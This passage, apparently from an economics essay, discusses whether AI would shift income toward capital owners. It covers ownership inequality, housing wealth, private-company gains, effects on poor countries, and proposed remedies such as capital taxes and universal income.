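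Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that AI could raise the share of income going to owners but doubts that the share would reach 100 percent. That would require either that machines be perfect substitutes for people at everything or that investment stay worthwhile however many machines there were. Investment could stop being worthwhile if land or energy ran short, or if rapid progress made equipment obsolete. An investor who wants a 5 percent return on a chip that loses 40 percent of its value in a year has to earn 45 percent of its price that year.

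Owners might therefore receive 60 or 70 percent of income instead of nearly all of it. But workers could still be much worse off. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse well before the last task is automated.

### Who owns the machines

Families did most of the work on American farms in 1910, so much of the labor a tractor saved was that of the family that bought it. A farmer who earned less from each bushel of corn might also own land that later rose in value. Gains and losses often fell on the same household, except among tenants and hired hands. An office worker who loses a job to AI is much less likely to own the AI than a farm family was to own the tractor that replaced its labor.

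Suppose an economy produces $100 a year, of which workers receive $60 and owners $40. AI then doubles output to $200 and cuts the workers' share to 30 percent. Workers still receive $60 and owners receive $140, so owners get the whole gain. If everyone owned an equal part of the machines, everyone would gain equally. A family with no investments gains only if prices fall faster than its wages.

Ownership in the United States is very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. As of 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no stock. If all income came from wealth and every kind of wealth paid the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75, higher than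 any country has recorded.

Many people's main asset is a house, and Trammell and Patel think houses would gain little value from automation. They write that land might eventually become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world, and that the very rich might bid up the price of the most beautiful beaches. But most of a house's value usually comes from the building or from being near other people, not from the land itself. Ordinary homeowners might therefore gain much less than the farmers who owned land when farmland prices rose after the war.

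Trammell and Patel also worry that small investors can't buy into the most promising companies. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19 percent in 2025. Anthropic has since gone public, so anyone with a brokerage account can buy its shares. But the earlier gains went to its founders, employees and private investors, much as rising land prices benefited farmers who already owned land.

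Poor countries could also lose their best route to growth. For decades, many have caught up by importing machines and methods that made their large workforces more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that if machines can run without workers, a country's income will depend mostly on the capital and natural resources it already has.

Governments could spread the gains through taxes or public ownership. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. Trammell and Patel favor a worldwide tax on capital that takes a larger share from the rich. Albrecht objects that such a tax would discourage investment, which raises wages as long as machines need workers. The two positions are compatible if the tax starts only once machines no longer need workers, but by then owners would have had years to build up their wealth.
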